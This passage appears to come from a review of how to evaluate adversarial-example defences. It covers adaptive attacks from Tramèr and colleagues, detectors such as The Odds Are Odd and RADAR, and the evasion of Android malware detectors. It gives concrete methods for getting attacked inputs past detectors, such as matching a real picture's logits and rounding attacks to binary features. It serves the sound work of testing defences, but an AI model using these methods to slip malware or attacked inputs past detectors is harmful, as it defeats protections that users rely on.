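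Kaul and colleagues found that average accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% for every k from 3 to 8, so the detector does just as well when its key has almost no effect. Unless some later step magnifies the tiny differences the key makes, an attacker who guesses the bits at random has nearly the same detector as the real one and does not need to steal or estimate the key. The 84% to 90% figures would then depend on how good the attack was, and there is reason to think it could have been better.

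### Thirteen defences and a simpler kind of attack

By 2020, designers of defences had mostly accepted that they should test against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that almost none did so in 2017, a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, although most had passed adaptive tests run by their own designers.

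They began each evaluation by looking in the paper and code for reasons the original attack might have failed. They tested those guesses, then built the simplest attack that dealt with the problem, adding complexity only when a simpler version failed. Sometimes small changes to the original attack were enough. The original evaluation of one defence, a group of jointly trained networks, used attacks of only ten short steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%, and a newer attack cut it to zero.

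One of their cases is directly relevant to attacks that stay in the benign region. A detector called The Odds Are Odd adds random noise to a picture and measures how much the predicted class's lead over each other class shrinks. The lead is the difference between the two classes' logits. The invented figures below show why this catches ordinary attacks, assuming the detector flags any picture where a lead shrinks by more than 3.

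| Picture | Lead | Average lead with noise | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dog | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cat attacked with PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Cat attacked with the smallest change that works | 0.1 | −4 | 4.1 |
| Cat given a real dog's logits | 6 | 4 | 2 |

PGD makes the network unusually confident, and an attack that looks for the smallest change stops right beside a class boundary, where noise easily tips the picture back. Both habits come from the attack's objective, and nothing forces an attacker to keep them. Tramèr and colleagues chose a real picture x_t from another class and minimised

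$$\|z(x') - z(x_t)\|^2$$

so that the attacked picture x′ had nearly the same logits z as the real one. The detector's designers had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10 at the usual limit. The new attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector flagged 17% of the results, or 10% in a version that used ten kinds of noise. When the attackers also averaged over the noise, it flagged none.

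Matching the features of a real dog looks like the natural attack to try on the secret-bit detector. Like the imitation attack on the decoy shortcut, Kaul and colleagues' attack is designed to keep a cat's features close to the originals, which conflicts with changing its label. Matching a real dog's features would avoid that conflict. Kaul and colleagues report that a clean picture's neighbours in feature space mostly share its class, while its neighbours among the prime-rounded pictures are a mixture of classes. An attacked cat with a real dog's features should show the same combination.

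Tramèr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as templates. They point out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it, so withstanding a list of known attacks is only a basic check. AutoAttack was much less effective than their own attacks on two of the four defences that both had tested, and it cannot be applied directly to detectors.

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a persistent cycle of new defences and adaptive attacks that break them. It names adversarial training and randomised smoothing as two approaches that have held up. Randomised smoothing proves that no change below a certain size can alter the prediction, but that size is usually too small to cover every change that people would fail to notice.

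### A test for separated defences

No fixed procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence, but defences that separate feature regions have enough in common to share a minimum test. The tester starts by writing down the defender's final decision, including what happens to flagged inputs.

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) write out the decision rule for Android apps in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*. If the detector passes an app, the classifier's label stands. If the detector flags an app that the classifier calls malicious, the app counts as malicious. If the classifier calls the flagged app benign, the system either sets it aside for further analysis or treats it as malicious. The attacker therefore needs both a benign label and a pass from the detector. For a network with dummy classes, the written rule must include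 the step that turns dummy labels back into real ones.

The tester then needs an objective that indicates success only when this rule gives the wrong result. For a wrong label t and a detector that flags suspicion scores s above a threshold τ, one choice is to maximise

$$m_t(x') = \min\Big(z_t - \max_{i\neq t} z_i,\ \ \tau - s(x')\Big)$$

The value m_t is positive exactly when the network outputs t and the detector passes the picture. If t leads by 3 but the suspicion score is 0.2 above the threshold, m_t is −0.2, and the next step should lower the suspicion score. Orthogonal steps may help when changing the label conflicts with passing the detector. The tester tries every wrong label in turn and counts the defence as broken on that picture if any of them works. With dummy classes, each class's score is the higher of its real and dummy logits, and there is no detector term.

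Many published objectives fail this requirement. One defence had a separate scoring network for each class, and its designers attacked it by maximising the highest score among the wrong classes. Tramèr and colleagues note that raising every class's score by the same amount improves that objective without changing the prediction.

In the third part of the test, the tester removes the defender's additions, attacks the ordinary classifier alone, and submits the resulting inputs to the complete defence. If they get through, the hostile region is not attracting attacks. This can also show which part of a defence makes it robust. Tramèr and colleagues could not push accuracy below 15% on one defence that scrambled each picture before classifying it. When they attacked its classifier without the scrambling, accuracy still stayed above 10%, so the training had made the classifier itself somewhat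 robust.

The tester should also try attacks that don't rely on the defended network's gradients. One defence had activations that jumped so abruptly that its gradients were useless. Tramèr and colleagues took an average over 20,000 small random changes at each step and cut the defence's accuracy from 50% to 0.16%. Transferring adversarial examples from a substitute network takes less computation but is a weaker attack. They estimate that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a failed transfer is weak evidence that a defence is robust. If a transfer attack beats the white-box attack, however, the white-box attack is not working properly.

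The search must also suit the type of input. An Android app either has a given feature or lacks it, so an attack that works with fractions must round its result. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi improved only the rounding in one standard attack and raised its success rate against the strongest malware defence they tested from 8.25% to 36.82%. In earlier tests with 15 attacks, that defence's failure rate had been below 17%. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's own attack, designed for yes-or-no features, succeeded 94.56% of the time with no limit on the number of changes.

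Two simple checks can expose a faulty attack. Raising the perturbation limit should never lower the success rate, since the attacker can still use the smaller changes. With no limit, the attack should always succeed. Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen defences, including one for speech recognition. The designers' own unlimited attack on that defence did not always succeed, which convinced Tramèr and colleagues that the evaluation contained an error. Their corrected attack succeeded every time with small changes.

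The tester should report how often attacks succeed undetected at a fixed false positive rate. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting at least the detection rate at 1% false positives. The tester should also report results separately for each attack. If a detector faces 900 pictures from standard attacks and 100 from an adaptive one, a combined rate will mostly reflect the standard attacks.

| | Pictures | Flagged | Wrong label and not flagged |
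|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attacks | 900 | 891 | 9 |
| Adaptive attack | 100 | 5 | 90 |
| Together | 1,000 | 896 | 99 |

The overall detection rate is 89.6%, but a real attacker would use only the adaptive attack and succeed 90% of the time.

### Detectors trained on adaptive attacks

A defender can train a detector on adaptive attacks. One of the thirteen defences did this with a separate detector for each class, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to withstand their attacks. Its designers tested it with an adaptive attack that tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes, although only the detector for the predicted class matters. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one class at a time, which reduced robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 30% to 11%, at a 5% false positive rate. Another version of the defence used the detectors as the classifier, and its robust accuracy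 fell from 55% to 37%, slightly below that of ordinary adversarial training.

Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024), in *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, report much better results for RADAR, which leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to label images as benign or adversarial. After training on PGD examples, these detectors recognised PGD perfectly, but orthogonal and selective attacks usually evaded them. The average undetected success rate was between 84% and 99%, depending on the dataset, at a 5% false positive rate. They then trained the detectors for 20 more passes on new orthogonal attacks against the current detector. Undetected success fell to between 0% and 6% at a perturbation limit of 16/255, and was at most 17% at the other limits tested.

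However, RADAR's results fail one of the checks above. Lapid and colleagues found that attacks generally became less successful as the limit rose, and interpreted this as better detection. But any picture that gets past the detector at a small limit is also allowed at a larger one, so the attacks at larger limits must have missed some of these pictures.

The step size may be part of the reason. Each step was 0.03, or nearly 8 on the 0–255 scale, which is about half of the 16/255 limit. Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 with a limit of 8. Steps as large as 0.03 can jump back and forth over a solution. After the detector's extra training, the attacker's loss soon stopped improving. The researchers attribute this to robustness, but a failing attack could produce the same plateau.

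No outside group appears to have published a test of RADAR. The closest later evidence comes from *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026), which trains a different detector, also on adaptive attacks. This detector, the verifier, starts as a copy of the classifier and learns to label attacked pictures correctly. It flags a picture when it gives too little probability to the classifier's label.

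At a false positive rate of about 5%, between 51% and 58% of successful attacks within the usual 8/255 limit got past the verifier across three datasets. Training on adaptive attacks clearly helped, since at least 97% got past each of four other detectors when the attacks targeted those directly. In a separate comparison on CIFAR-10, leaving out this training raised the share that got past the verifier from 53.8% to 99.8%. But every attack aimed at one preselected wrong label, and an attacker who could try every wrong label would probably do better.

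Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tried training the verifier on attacks that imitate benign features. They added a term that pulled the attacked picture's activations towards those of clean pictures from the target class. On CIFAR-10, this made the verifier more accurate on clean pictures but worse at detection. 57% of PGD attacks got through, compared with 51% without the term. This may be because the finished verifier never checks those activations, so a real attacker could ignore them. The training attacks would then be weaker than they could be, because part of the perturbation is used for imitation.

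The verifier did much worse against an attack that limits the Euclidean length of the change to 3. About 95% of these attacks got past it on CIFAR-10 and on a set of house-number images, but only 38% did on STL-10, a set of larger photographs. Image size may explain the difference. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of about 1.7, so a limit of 3 allows much larger changes than any used to train the verifier. An STL-10 image at its usual size of 96 × 96 pixels has nine times as many values, so the same change has a length of about 5.2, and the limit of 3 is the tighter of the two.
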